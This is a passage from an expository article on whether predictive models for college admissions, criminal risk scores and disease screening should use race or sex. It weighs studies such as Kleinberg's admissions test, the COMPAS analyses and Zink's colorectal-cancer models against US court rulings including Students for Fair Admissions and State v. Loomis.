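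Leaving race out of the model does no harm if race only shifts every Black applicant's prediction by the same amount and the race-blind model weights the other inputs correctly. Both models then rank applicants within each group in the same order, and the college can admit the same class by changing one group's admission threshold. The argument for a race-aware model therefore depends on the race-blind model ranking applicants incorrectly within their own group.

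### The test on students from 1988

Kleinberg and colleagues described their test of the argument more fully in 2019. They used the National Education Longitudinal Study, in which the US Department of Education followed a nationally representative sample of eighth graders from 1988 to 2000. They kept the students who had attended a four-year college, 4,274 of them white and 469 Black. The outcome was a college grade average below 2.75, where a B is worth 3 points. About 18% of the white students and 31% of the Black students fell below that.

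The inputs came from high school and included scores on tests given as part of the study. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted three linear models and simulated a college that admits half of the students. For each model, they ranked Black and white students separately, admitted the top-ranked Black students up to a chosen number, and filled the remaining places from the top of the white list. Varying that number produced a curve relating the share of Black students admitted to the share of admitted students with low grades. Under every model, admitting a larger share of Black students meant more low grades, but the race-aware model had the fewest low grades for any given share. The table compares classes in which 14% of students go on to earn low grades.

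| Model | Use of race | Black share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | 7% |
| Pre-processed | Shifts the inputs so that both groups have the same averages | 11% |
| Aware | Predicts with race as an input | 19% |

Pre-processing helps because a blind model partly uses test scores as a proxy for race, which can distort the weight it gives them. Setting the groups' average scores equal removes that distortion, but each test still has the same weight for everyone. The aware model can also weight a test differently for each group.

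Kleinberg and colleagues then sorted the Black students into ten equal groups by predicted risk, once with the blind model and once with the aware model. The two models placed many students in different groups. The aware model even placed some students from the blind model's second-riskiest tenth in the safest tenth. A college using the blind model would reject these students and admit other Black students with worse prospects.

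The direction of the result is easier to trust than its size. Half of the 4,743 students is about 2,370 places. If each student counts equally, a 19% Black share of those places is about 450 people, nearly all of the 469 Black students in the sample. Ranking Black applicants more accurately can't change much when almost all of them get in, so ranking alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 7% to 19%. White applicants would also lose about 285 places if the Black share rose from 7% to 19%.

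### Why the same test score can mean different things

Kleinberg and colleagues found that the links between high school records and college grades differ by race. A race-blind model can therefore rank Black applicants in the wrong order, and a separate admission threshold for them would not change that order. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that test scores and school grades predict college grades equally well for white students, so a blind model trained mostly on white students weights each at 50%. For Black students, the best weights are 75% for school grades and 25% for test scores. Black applicant A has a test score of 70 and school grades of 50, and Black applicant B has 50 and 66. The blind model scores A at 60 and B at 58, while the best weights for Black students give A 55 and B 62.

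The blind model gives A 60 and B 58, while the correct weights give A 55 and B 62. The college cannot admit B without also admitting A, no matter how far it lowers the blind model's threshold for Black applicants.

The data show that the slopes differ but not why. One possible cause is measurement error, if the test is less reliable for one group than for the other. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, suggest another cause with a hypothetical software company. In their example, minority students have avoided elective computer science courses because they felt alienated there, so the number of such courses on a transcript predicts performance well for the majority but hardly at all for the minority.

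Kleinberg and colleagues compare two applicants who both scored 1,100 on the SAT. One grew up near New Trier, a wealthy Chicago suburb with some of the best public schools in the country, and the other in Englewood, a poor part of the city with one of its highest homicide rates. The Englewood student almost certainly had to overcome more to reach that score. This is a good argument for giving a model information about an applicant's circumstances, but a college could include the neighborhood, school and family income directly, so adding race helps only if it carries information that these inputs miss.

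### What the argument assumes

The theorem assumes that the predicted outcome is the one the college cares about. Grades are an imperfect measure of that outcome because students choose easier or harder courses and colleges differ in how strictly they grade. Grades can also carry label bias, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' example of a university where a climate hostile to women lowers their grades.

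Rambachan and colleagues reply that a biased outcome is still useful if it carries some information about the true one. The planner predicts the biased outcome as accurately as possible, using race as one of the predictors, and then corrects the predictions using what she believes about the bias. If professors mark every Black student down by 0.2 points, the ranking of Black students is unaffected, and a lower threshold for them solves the problem. If professors do this only in engineering, the ranking is wrong, and the planner can correct it only if she knows where the bias lies. The argument is mathematically valid, but a college may not know enough about the bias to apply it.

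The theorem also assumes that predictions are correct. In this sample, an aware model with separate weights for Black students had to learn them from 469 people, about 143 of whom had low grades. Estimates from so few people are imprecise, and a single college would often have fewer. With too little data, an aware model can rank Black applicants less accurately than a blind model that uses weights learned from the majority.

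Finally, the theorem assumes a well-intentioned planner. Rambachan and colleagues also study a regulator who oversees many firms, some of them prejudiced, and assume that race predicts nothing once the other inputs are known. In that setting, the regulator does best by auditing each firm's data, training and decision rule, allowing every input that predicts the outcome, and banning race. The case for a race-aware model is therefore weaker when race adds little information and outsiders cannot trust whoever sets the thresholds.

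### When the law allows one threshold only

If a college may use race in its predictions but must apply the same threshold to everyone, a race-aware model still selects the class with the best expected grades, but it may select fewer Black students than a race-blind model would. In the employment studies, adding race would have lowered the predictions for most Black applicants. If college grades follow that pattern, the benefit to Black applicants in the 1988 data depends on the separate thresholds.

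If the law also requires a blind model, the theorem no longer applies. A college that wants more diversity cannot set a different threshold for one group, so it has to change the scoring formula. *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (Fryer, Loury and Yuret, 2006) describes how. Suppose test scores and extracurricular activities both predict performance, and racial groups differ less in activities than in test scores. A college can admit more students from the lower-scoring group by giving activities more weight than their value as a predictor justifies. Some applicants with high scores and few activities then lose their places to applicants with lower scores and more activities, whatever their race.

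Texas and Florida had already adopted policies of this type, guaranteeing places at their public universities to the top 10% and 20%, respectively, of each public high school's graduates. Fryer and colleagues used data on students at seven selective colleges and universities to estimate how much academic performance would fall if colleges used such blind methods instead of openly considering race. The estimated loss was about as large as the loss from ignoring standardized test scores. They also argue, based on a theoretical model of applicants' effort, that students would work less hard once a formula stopped rewarding the traits that matter for performance.

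Kleinberg and colleagues' advice not to adjust the predictions thus holds only where a college may set different admission thresholds by race. Under a race-blind rule, a college that values diversity has a reason to make its predictions less accurate.

### The Supreme Court on race in admissions

In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003) the Supreme Court struck down the University of Michigan's undergraduate admissions system, which gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 extra points on a 150-point scale. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the admissions policy of Michigan's law school, which read each application as a whole and considered race without giving it a fixed weight. The Court accepted that a diverse student body was a compelling interest but required colleges to consider each applicant as an individual.

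Ho and Xiang argued in 2020 that these rulings would forbid most of the methods computer scientists had proposed for making algorithms fairer. Lowering a threshold by 20 points for one group is the same as giving its members 20 points. Some defenders had argued that a model with many inputs resembles the law school's approach because race is only one factor among many. Ho and Xiang replied that Michigan's point system also counted grades, test scores, school quality and other factors. A human reader could give race a large weight if the weight was not expressed as a number, but a formula always contains that number. The two-threshold rule was therefore already unlawful for a public university when Kleinberg and colleagues published their theorem.

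In June 2023, the Supreme Court held in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. The majority found that goals such as training future leaders were too vague for a court to measure, that race inevitably counted against some applicants because places are limited, and that the programs relied on stereotypes and had no end date. Private colleges that accept federal money must follow the same standard as public ones.

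The ruling bars separate thresholds by race. It very probably also bars race-aware predictions with a single threshold, since weighting a test score differently for Black applicants means drawing a conclusion about a person from their race. The Court's objection to stereotypes applies even if a college uses race for accuracy and not as a preference.

Under the majority opinion, colleges may still consider an applicant's own account of how race has affected their life, provided they credit a quality such as courage or leadership and not the applicant's race. They may not use essays to bring back the system the Court struck down. The Court did not decide whether military academies may consider race. It also did not decide whether a college may adopt race-neutral criteria because they will increase diversity, or how far a college may use race to check a race-blind model for errors.

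Ho and Xiang had proposed a different legal basis for race-aware algorithms, drawn from cases on government contracts. Courts have let a public body favor minority-owned firms, for instance by treating their bids as lower than they are, if the remedy matches the harm and there is strong evidence that the body took part in past discrimination. Under this approach, Michigan might have defended its 20 points by showing that preferences for the children of alumni had put minority applicants at a 20-point disadvantage on average.

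The 2023 majority still recognized remedying specific, identified discrimination as a compelling interest, so this route remains open in principle. But the earlier discrimination must have been illegal, and preferences for alumni's children are not in themselves illegal under federal law, so the Michigan example would probably fail today. The route also does little for applicants whose disadvantage comes from poor schools or segregated neighborhoods, for which the college is not responsible. Ho and Xiang acknowledged this weakness and warned that the case law was unstable.

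### Removing race from an admissions ranking

Some colleges use algorithms to decide which applications their staff should read first. The order matters because the class may be full before staff reach a good applicant further down. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) examines how the 2023 ruling would change such a ranking at a selective, engineering-focused American university. The researchers trained a model on 44,293 applications from three years to predict which applicants the university had admitted, then applied it to 15,540 applications from the following year. The top-ranked fifth formed a pool for early review.

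With all inputs, underrepresented minorities (Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants) made up 53% of the top pool, compared with 16% of all applicants. When Lee and colleagues removed the 12 inputs related to race, the minority share of the top pool fell to 20%. Of roughly 2,530 minority applicants, the number in the top pool fell from about 1,650 to about 620, so around 1,000 places went to other applicants. Removing the applicant's intended major instead left the minority share almost unchanged, at 52%.

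The average test score was only slightly higher in the new pool, rising from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. The share of the pool that the university had admitted or waitlisted rose from 47% to 49%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The model in this experiment predicted the university's past decisions, whereas the one trained on the 1988 data predicted students' grades. The university made those decisions when it could favor minority applicants, so the fall from 53% to 20% mainly measures how much race had counted in them. It does not show that race made the ranking more accurate. Test scores also do little to distinguish applicants in this pool, because the average is already near the maximum and about a third of applicants sent none.

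Lee and colleagues also asked how much an applicant's place in the top pool depends on chance. They trained the same model 1,000 times, each time on a different random sample of the same past applications. If M₁ of M models put an applicant in the top pool and M₀ do not, the applicant's self-consistency is

1 − 2M₀M₁ / (M(M − 1)),

which is the probability that two randomly chosen models agree. Lee and colleagues called an outcome consistent if this was at least 0.95, meaning that about 975 of the 1,000 models agreed.

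| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently in the top pool | 9% | 5% |
| Consistently outside it | 60% | 53% |
| Depends on the sample | 31% | 42% |

Since the pool holds 20% of applicants, about three quarters of its members in any one run of the model without race are there partly because of the random sample. Arbitrariness rose for Hispanic, Asian, white and multiracial applicants. It fell slightly for Black applicants, but only because the models left them out more consistently. Arbitrariness probably rose overall because race had helped to explain the old decisions, and the model has less information without it.

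Removing the race inputs may not be enough to comply with the ruling, because a model trained on decisions from before 2023 can learn to favor applicants based on proxies for race, such as phrases in application essays. A college could avoid this by training on later decisions or on students' grades.

### More data instead of group membership

In *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*, Reich (2021) proposes helping disadvantaged groups by learning more about their members. As with the carpenters' test, uncertain predictions tend to exclude a larger share of the capable people in a group with a lower average. This also happens when models don't use group membership, because their other inputs correlate with it.

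The effect on qualified applicants follows from a simple identity. For each group,

share of qualified applicants accepted = accuracy × acceptance rate / qualification rate,

where accuracy is the share of accepted applicants who turn out to be qualified. Suppose groups H and L each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 in H and 300 in L are qualified. The college accepts 600 from H and 300 from L, with an accuracy of 80% for H and 70% for L. It has found 480 of the 600 qualified people in H, or 80%, but only 210 of the 300 in L, or 70%.

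To find 80% of the qualified people in L, the college must either accept at least 343 people from that group or raise its accuracy to 80%. Reich proves more generally that when groups differ in their qualification rates, a decision-maker can give qualified people an equal chance only by accepting more of the disadvantaged group than its share of the qualified, or by predicting its members' outcomes more accurately. Affirmative action is the first approach. Reich calls the second "Affirmative Information" and presents it as a possible substitute after the 2023 ruling.

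Reich found that when the decision-maker was selective, collecting extra data helped qualified members of disadvantaged groups more than using a group-aware model. It could also benefit the decision-maker, depending on what the data cost to collect. Extra data can identify strong applicants whom a group-aware model would miss because their existing records do not show their ability, however those records are weighted.

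The legal advantage is less clear than it seems, because a college that offered an extra interview or test only to Black applicants would again be treating people differently by race. It could instead offer one to applicants from poor families or from schools with few advanced courses, but it would then miss some of the students it hopes to reach. Collecting the extra data from everyone would improve predictions for all groups, but the gap between them might remain.

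Many colleges had stopped requiring standardized test scores during the pandemic. Lee and colleagues report that the share of colleges on the Common App, a shared application platform, that required scores fell from 55% in 2019 to 4% in 2023, and the share of applicants who sent them fell from 76% to 45%. Test scores show racial and economic gaps, but there is evidence that they help colleges find strong applicants from underrepresented groups. By the time colleges could no longer consider race, many therefore already knew less about their applicants than they had a few years earlier.

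## Criminal risk scores: sex is sometimes used, race is not

American judges and probation officers use risk scores when they decide whom to hold before trial, whom to send to prison and how closely to supervise people afterwards. A score estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime, which in practice usually means how likely the police are to arrest them again. Designers generally leave race out because they believe the law forbids it. But some tools use sex, and in 2016 Wisconsin's highest court accepted this because it makes the scores more accurate.

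### Scores that ignore sex

Federal probation officers score people at the start of their supervision with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which leaves out sex. In 2016 Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp compared the scores of 14,310 federal offenders with their later arrests. *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, Palo Alto University's summary of their paper, reports that the PCRA predicted arrests well for both sexes but overstated women's risk. Among people with 10 to 12 points (moderate risk), 52% of the men and 37% of the women reoffended. Men were 1.53 times as likely as women with the same score to be arrested for any crime, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one.

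The score distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk people about equally well within each sex, so a designer could correct most of the error with one adjustment for sex and no interaction terms. Skeem and colleagues suggested the simpler option of keeping the score and interpreting it differently for women and men. An officer would then read 11 points as a 37% risk for a woman and a 52% risk for a man.

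Critics worry that such a reading punishes men for their sex. Skeem and colleagues replied that men scored only slightly higher than women on average. Men's longer criminal records explained the whole difference, and sentencing guidelines already count those records. In a separate study of more than 34,000 offenders, Skeem and Lowenkamp found that Black and white people with the same PCRA score had roughly the same chance of arrest. On this evidence, a tool that predicts arrests needs to include sex but not race.

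The best-known commercial tool is COMPAS, which rates people from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending within two years. In *Fairness by Gender*, the data scientist Allen Downey compared its ratings of men and women in Broward County, Florida.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Faced a new charge within two years | 47% | 36% |
| Faced a new charge, among those rated high risk | 64% | 51% |
| Faced no new charge, among those rated low risk | 67% | 76% |

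At every COMPAS score, women were less likely than men to face a new charge. This is odd because COMPAS, unlike the PCRA, takes sex into account.

### The Wisconsin ruling on sex

Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had relied partly on his COMPAS scores. The judge had ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk tools, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis argued, among other things, that COMPAS scores depend on gender and that due process gives a defendant the right not to be sentenced on that basis.

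Because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret, the two sides could not agree on how it used sex. Loomis believed the formula counted being male as a risk factor. The state said officials gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with a "norming" group of their own sex. The state argued that a tool that ignored sex would be wrong about both men and women, because they reoffend at different rates.

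In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the objection. It found that using sex makes the scores more accurate, which benefits defendants as well as the courts, and serves no discriminatory purpose. It also found that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him. The court did limit the use of COMPAS scores, which may inform a sentence but not determine it. Every report that contains a score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that no study has validated the tool for Wisconsin, that there are doubts about how it classifies minority offenders, and that it needs continued updating.

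The ruling leaves open whether using sex in a risk score violates equal protection. Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren*, the beer case, to show that an accurate statistic about men can still be an unconstitutional reason to treat them differently. But he brought no equal protection claim, so the court did not apply the intermediate scrutiny that such a claim would have triggered. Another defendant could still bring that claim.

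The court's reasoning also fits badly with the state's description of the tool. A model that uses sex to predict reoffending lowers women's scores, because women reoffend less. But a tool that ranks each woman only against other women gives her a higher rank than a man with an identical record gets among men, because fewer women have records like hers. This is the same operation as race-norming in the job offices, and it makes a score of 7 mean the same rank within each sex but a different risk. Downey's figures for Florida fit that pattern, although Broward County may have used different comparison groups from Wisconsin.

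### Race and the two kinds of error

None of the 137 questions on the COMPAS questionnaire asks about race. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) nevertheless found that, among Broward County defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

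Both were describing the same scores. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of those rated high risk who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the tool wrongly rates low risk. The share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly rates high risk is then

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

In Downey's analysis, 35.7% of the women reoffended. Of the women labeled higher risk, 51.3% reoffended, and 39.2% of the women who reoffended had been labeled lower risk. These figures imply that about 32% of the women who did not reoffend had been labeled higher risk. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot match them on all three of the other measures. COMPAS's higher-risk labels were correct about equally often for Black and white defendants, so the two groups had different error rates. Men and women had similar error rates, so the share of higher-risk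 labels that were correct differed by sex.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that whether a score means the same thing in each group bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, while the balance of errors between groups bears on how the judge should treat them. She doesn't think a gap in errors proves unfairness, because a group with a higher recorded rate of reoffending will have more people wrongly rated high risk even under an impartial rule. But she regards the gap as a reason to check the data and ask why the rates differ.

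Better predictions reduce both kinds of error, and Hellman thinks letting the tool use race is the most promising way to get them. For example, if unstable housing predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones, a model that ignores race needlessly raises the scores of Black defendants who move often. Similarly, if police are more likely to arrest Black dealers than white dealers, an arrest for dealing is weaker evidence of how a Black defendant differs from other people, and a model that ignores race gives it too much weight.

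### Separate tracks and separate thresholds

Hellman distinguishes two ways of using race. A court could apply a different threshold to each race, for instance by labelling white defendants high risk from a score of 6 and Black defendants from a score of 8. She accepts that this would trigger strict scrutiny and probably fail it. A model could instead have separate "tracks", using race only to decide which other facts count. It would consider housing only for white defendants, and everyone would face the same threshold. Hellman argues that this need not be disparate treatment, in which case strict scrutiny would not apply.

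Hellman draws the argument from two situations in which courts have allowed racial classifications. The first is the census question about race, which a federal judge in Texas upheld in *Morales v. Daley* (2000) without applying strict scrutiny, because collecting information differs from acting on it. She infers that a classification must affect people fairly directly to count as disparate treatment. The second is a police search in Oneonta, New York. After a crime victim described her attacker as a Black man, police sought out and questioned the town's Black residents. A federal appeals court found no violation in 2000, because the police were acting on a belief about witnesses, not about Black people.

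Hellman thinks tracks resemble both situations. Race affects the score only remotely, by determining which other inputs are used. The model generalizes about what unstable housing indicates for people of a given race, not about the race itself. She adds that the Supreme Court has not ruled on either situation and that the case law may be too inconsistent to support a principle.

The philosophers Duncan Purves and Jeremy Davis disagree. In *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* (2023), they imagine two defendants, one white and one Black, who are alike in everything else the tool considers. Each has two convictions for drug possession and six points from other factors. The white track adds two points per conviction and the Black track adds one, to allow for heavier policing of Black people. The white defendant scores 10 and the Black defendant 8. With the threshold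 at 10, only the white defendant is rated high risk. His race is the sole reason, so its effect on the rating seems direct.

Purves and Davis argue that tracks cannot be defended on the ground that race enters early in the calculation, with other steps in between. They say a programmer could move the racial adjustment to the last step and produce identical scores, and that the order of the steps cannot matter morally. They also reject the comparison with the police search. Using a fact about housing to make a prediction about a defendant requires assuming that Black people with unstable housing reoffend at a certain rate, which is a generalization about Black people, even if it covers only some of them.

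Their example also supports them because separate tracks are in effect a set of thresholds that vary with a person's record. If a court scored everyone on the white track, it could reproduce the results of the Black track by using a threshold of 12 for Black defendants with two drug convictions, 11 for those with one, and 10 for those with none. A court that forbids separate thresholds therefore has little reason to allow separate tracks. Hellman also wrote before the 2023 admissions ruling, in which the Supreme Court objected to racial stereotypes. That objection makes her position harder to defend.

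Purves and Davis find a moral difference between race-specific thresholds and race-specific tracks. If the threshold for a high-risk rating is higher for Black defendants, every white defendant would prefer to face that threshold. But if the white track counts unstable housing and the Black track counts low education, some white defendants would do better on the Black track and others worse. More accurate tracks could also reduce the share of harmless people rated high risk in both groups.

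They still do not conclude that separate thresholds are wrong. A college place that goes to one applicant is lost to another, but a tool can classify any number of defendants as low risk. Raising the threshold for Black defendants does not change how white defendants are classified. This argument leaves out the victims of defendants whom courts release because of the higher threshold. Much violent crime occurs within racial groups, so the law professor Aziz Huq proposes weighing the costs and benefits for a minority group as a whole, including crime victims. Hellman objects that a benefit to other Black people cannot make up for unfair treatment of the Black people the tool scores.

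### Using race in training and then removing it

In 2020, Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie proposed methods that use race to build the formula and neutralize race when the tool scores a defendant. Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom* describes two of them, which Yang and Dobbie call "colorblinding inputs" and "minorities-as-whites".

The colorblinding method starts by fitting a formula that includes race:

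risk = a + b × past arrests + c × race,

where race is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white ones. Because c captures the average difference between the groups, b measures only what an arrest adds among people of the same race. To score a defendant, the court enters the same number for everyone in place of race, such as the average. Two people with the same arrests then get the same score. The minorities-as-whites method fits the formula to white defendants alone and applies it to everyone.

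In an invented example, half of the defendants are Black, with an average of four past arrests, and half are white, with an average of two. The standard deviation is two arrests in each group. The chance of a new arrest is 20%, plus 5 percentage points per past arrest, plus 10 points for Black defendants. A race-blind model attributes part of those 10 points to past arrests, which are more common among Black defendants, so it adds 6 points per past arrest instead of 5.

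| | Aware model | Blind model | Colorblinding method |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendant with 2 arrests | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Black defendant with 4 arrests | 50% | 46% | 45% |
| Gap | 20 points | 12 points | 10 points |

The colorblinding method removes the blind model's extra point per arrest. The aware model produces the widest gap because it explicitly adds the 10 points for race.

Yang and Dobbie tested their methods on records of New York City arraignments from 2008 to 2013. They found that almost every input a risk tool might use correlates with race, so a designer can't solve the problem by deleting proxies for race. With either method, courts could wrongly detain fewer Black defendants before trial than they do with the tools in use.

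Because the method uses race only in training, defendants with identical records get identical scores, which is a legal advantage over tracks and separate thresholds. But its predictions are less accurate when measured against the records. In the example, the method predicts a 45% chance of arrest for a Black defendant whose recorded chance is 50%. The minorities-as-whites method also gives Black defendants the white weight for unstable housing, which is the error Hellman's tracks are meant to correct. Whether a prediction below the recorded rate is a mistake depends on how much one trusts the records.

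### When arrests stand in for crimes

Most risk tools learn from arrests, which are prone to label bias because an arrest depends on both what a person did and where the police were looking. Suppose 40% of white people and 40% of Black people released commit another crime, but police catch half of the white reoffenders and three quarters of the Black ones because they patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily. The recorded reoffending rate will be 20% for the white group and 30% for the Black group.

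An aware model trained on these records predicts 20% for white defendants and 30% for Black defendants. These predictions are perfectly calibrated to the records but wrong about actual crime. If the groups are equally large and the other inputs reveal nothing about race, a blind model predicts 25% for everyone. A court that detains anyone above 28% would detain every Black defendant under the aware model and nobody under the blind one. The colorblinding method also predicts 25% for everyone, because c captures the effect of heavier policing.

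Past arrests, as an input, are distorted in the same way. An aware model could correct for this by giving each arrest less weight for Black defendants, but only if the outcome it predicts is sound, as with the teachers' letters of recommendation. Suppose two people each commit four crimes before their release and four afterwards, and police catch the white person half of the time and the Black person three quarters of the time.

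| | Crimes before | Arrests before | Crimes after | Arrests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Black person | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A formula that predicts as many future arrests as past arrests is exactly right for both people. Adding race would not improve its predictions, and a calibration check would show no error. Yet the Black person's score is 50% higher for the same conduct. The colorblinding method does not fix this, because c is zero when past arrests already explain the whole difference in future arrests.

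This limits what the PCRA study on race can prove. Skeem and Lowenkamp found that Black and white offenders with equal scores were equally likely to be arrested. A fair tool would produce this result, but so could a biased one if the same policing had shaped both past and future arrests. The evidence on sex is more robust. The gap between men and women with the same score was larger for violent crimes (2.27 times) than for all crimes (1.53 times). If police were simply quicker to arrest men for minor offences, the gap should have been smaller for violent crimes, where police have less discretion.

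The most direct remedy is to predict an outcome that policing distorts less. Hellman cites the law professor Sandra Mayson's proposal to use only arrests for serious violent crime, which probably match offending more closely than drug arrests do. Such arrests are rarer, so a model has fewer cases to learn from. Correcting the scores afterwards requires knowing how much more often police catch offenders from one group than from another, and nobody has a reliable count of crimes that did not lead to an arrest.

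### Adding race to a million and a half cases

Much of the debate rests on the COMPAS data, which cover about 7,000 people in one Florida county. Ash, Goel and colleagues (2023) assembled a larger dataset, *WCLD*, of 1.5 million criminal cases from Wisconsin's courts. About 65% of the cases involve white defendants and 23% Black defendants. The records show a new crime within two years of judgment in 40% of the white defendants' cases, 46% of the Black defendants' and 56% of the Native American defendants'.

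In experiments on these records, Ash and colleagues trained two types of model on sex, age, type of offence and criminal history, and then added race. Accuracy hardly changed, but more of the errors fell on Black defendants. Adding facts about the defendant's neighborhood, such as median income and population density, instead narrowed the racial gaps in both types of model. This is surprising because neighborhood is a well-known proxy for race, and an earlier study of the COMPAS data found that adding it widened the gaps.

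They also trained a separate model for each racial group, which is the purest form of Hellman's tracks. The model for Black defendants was slightly more accurate than one blind model for everybody. It rated more Black defendants high risk, including more who did not reoffend, and missed fewer who did. The model for white defendants was about as accurate as the blind model, but it rated fewer of them high risk, including fewer who did not reoffend, and missed more who did. Purves and Davis had hoped that tracks would lower the share of people rated high risk among those who do not reoffend in both groups, but it fell only in the white group.

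This result is unsurprising given the formula for f. A separate model for the Black group reflects that group's higher recorded rate and predicts more reoffending for its members, so more of those who would not reoffend score above the threshold. Ash and colleagues warn that the effect depends on how the data were generated and may not hold elsewhere. Purves and Davis, however, report that Skeem and Lowenkamp found in 2020 that giving an algorithm access to race could reduce the imbalance in errors while preserving most of its predictive value. The studies may disagree because designers can use race either to fit the records more closely or to bring the groups' error rates closer together.

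The age of the training data also mattered. Ash and colleagues trained models on two years of cases at a time and tested them on later cases. The gap between Black and white defendants in the rate of false high-risk ratings was 8 percentage points for models trained on the earliest period and under 2 for those trained on the latest. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so an agency that monitored only accuracy would have missed this difference.

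The records have weaknesses that affect any aware model. The agency that files a case supplies the defendant's race, and the courts describe this information as subjective. About 5% of defendants appear as white in some cases and as another race in others, so an aware model could score them differently depending on who filled in the form. Outcomes are also hard to measure for people serving long sentences, because they have little opportunity to reoffend. Ash and colleagues therefore treated the outcome as missing for anyone sentenced to more than 180 days, which removes many of the most serious cases.

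### Prediction from an unequal past

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Mayson argues that adjusting the inputs cannot solve the problem. Any prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past, so if police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate model will predict more arrests of Black people. She compares prediction to a mirror. In her view, removing race and its proxies blurs the reflection, and forcing the groups' results to match distorts it to fit an assumption that nobody has shown to be true.

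She does not favor returning to judges' unaided judgment either, because judges also reason from past experience and their bias is harder to see. In her view, the outcome a tool predicts matters most. If courts care about serious crime but have no data that fairly represent it, they have no basis for predicting it and should not predict the risk of any arrest instead just because that is easier to measure.

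The 40% example supports her, because neither a blind nor an aware model could have recovered the true rate of offending from the arrest records alone. Her argument is less persuasive against using sex, where a blind tool adds its own error by mixing women's records with men's. Past unequal treatment may also have raised actual offending, so that the records are accurate. Hellman gives the example of a parole board that denies release to prisoners who were abused as children, because such prisoners reoffend more often. The prediction may be correct, but the board further harms people because someone else wronged them. A related 2025 paper, *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, tests statistically whether factors beyond the risk scores contribute to racial gaps in reoffending over time.

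Mayson's main proposal is to respond to high scores with support instead of detention. A wrong high-risk rating would then do much less harm, and a model that gave Black defendants higher scores would direct more help to them. Hellman agrees in principle but expects practical and political resistance. Federal probation officers already use the PCRA partly to decide who receives the most intensive services.

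## Disease risk: cancer and diabetes predictions with and without race

Doctors use predictive models to decide whom to screen for a disease, whom to treat before it develops and how closely to watch patients afterwards. A cancer diagnosis is a more reliable outcome to train a model on than an arrest. Screening one more patient seldom means turning another away, so patients' interests conflict less than those of job applicants. Most patients, like their doctors, want accurate predictions.

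Doctors still disagree about whether these models should include race. Critics fear that including it encourages doctors to see biological differences where the causes are poverty, environment and poor access to care. Some hospitals have removed race from their tools, including a kidney function equation whose race adjustment had delayed care for Black patients.

### Family histories that go unrecorded

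Colorectal cancer runs in families, so doctors often screen people earlier or more often if a relative has had it. They learn about relatives by asking, and the resulting records are better for white patients than for others. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) tests how this affects predictions. The data come from a study that enrolled people in 12 southeastern states from 2002 to 2009, mostly at community health centers. The sample was 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 without colorectal cancer, 69% of them Black and 31% white.

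Over the next ten years, 1.5% of the Black participants and 1.3% of the white participants developed colorectal cancer. But 5.9% of Black participants had reported a relative with the disease, compared with 8.4% of white participants, and Black participants were more likely not to know whether they had one (7.2% compared with 4.4%).

Among white participants of the same age, a recorded family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74. Among Black participants it multiplied them by 0.98, so it predicted nothing. (The odds are the chance of getting the disease divided by the chance of not getting it. For a rare disease, they are almost the same as the risk.)

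Zink and colleagues then built two models with the inputs of a National Institutes of Health risk calculator, such as age, sex, past screening and smoking. The blind model multiplied everyone's odds by 1.26 for a recorded family history. The aware model added race and an interaction term between race and family history:

log odds = other inputs + a × Black + b × history + c × (Black × history).

The estimates multiply the odds by 1.38 for being Black, by 1.80 for a recorded history, and by a further 0.564 when both apply. The table gives the odds relative to an otherwise identical white participant with no recorded history.

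| | No recorded family history | Recorded family history |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Black | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The race-aware model assigns all Black participants a somewhat raised risk and gives almost no weight to their recorded family history. The race-blind model gives recorded family history the same weight for everyone, so it predicts lower risk when the entry is blank, even where a blank does not indicate lower risk.

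Black participants made up 66.1% of the half that the race-blind model ranked as higher risk, and 74.4% of the half that the race-aware model ranked as higher risk. For every 1,000 people a clinic flagged this way, the race-aware model would therefore flag about 83 more Black participants and 83 fewer white participants. Judging by the cancer rates, Black participants had about 72% of the cancers, which is closer to the race-aware model's share. The race-blind model also underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants, and the race-aware model was better calibrated for both groups.

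Adding race barely changed overall accuracy. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who gets the disease above a random person who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With race included, the AUC rose from 0.606 to 0.613 for the whole sample and from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants, and it stayed about the same for white participants. A developer who looked only at the AUC would probably have dropped race as useless.

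### Why poor records weaken a predictor

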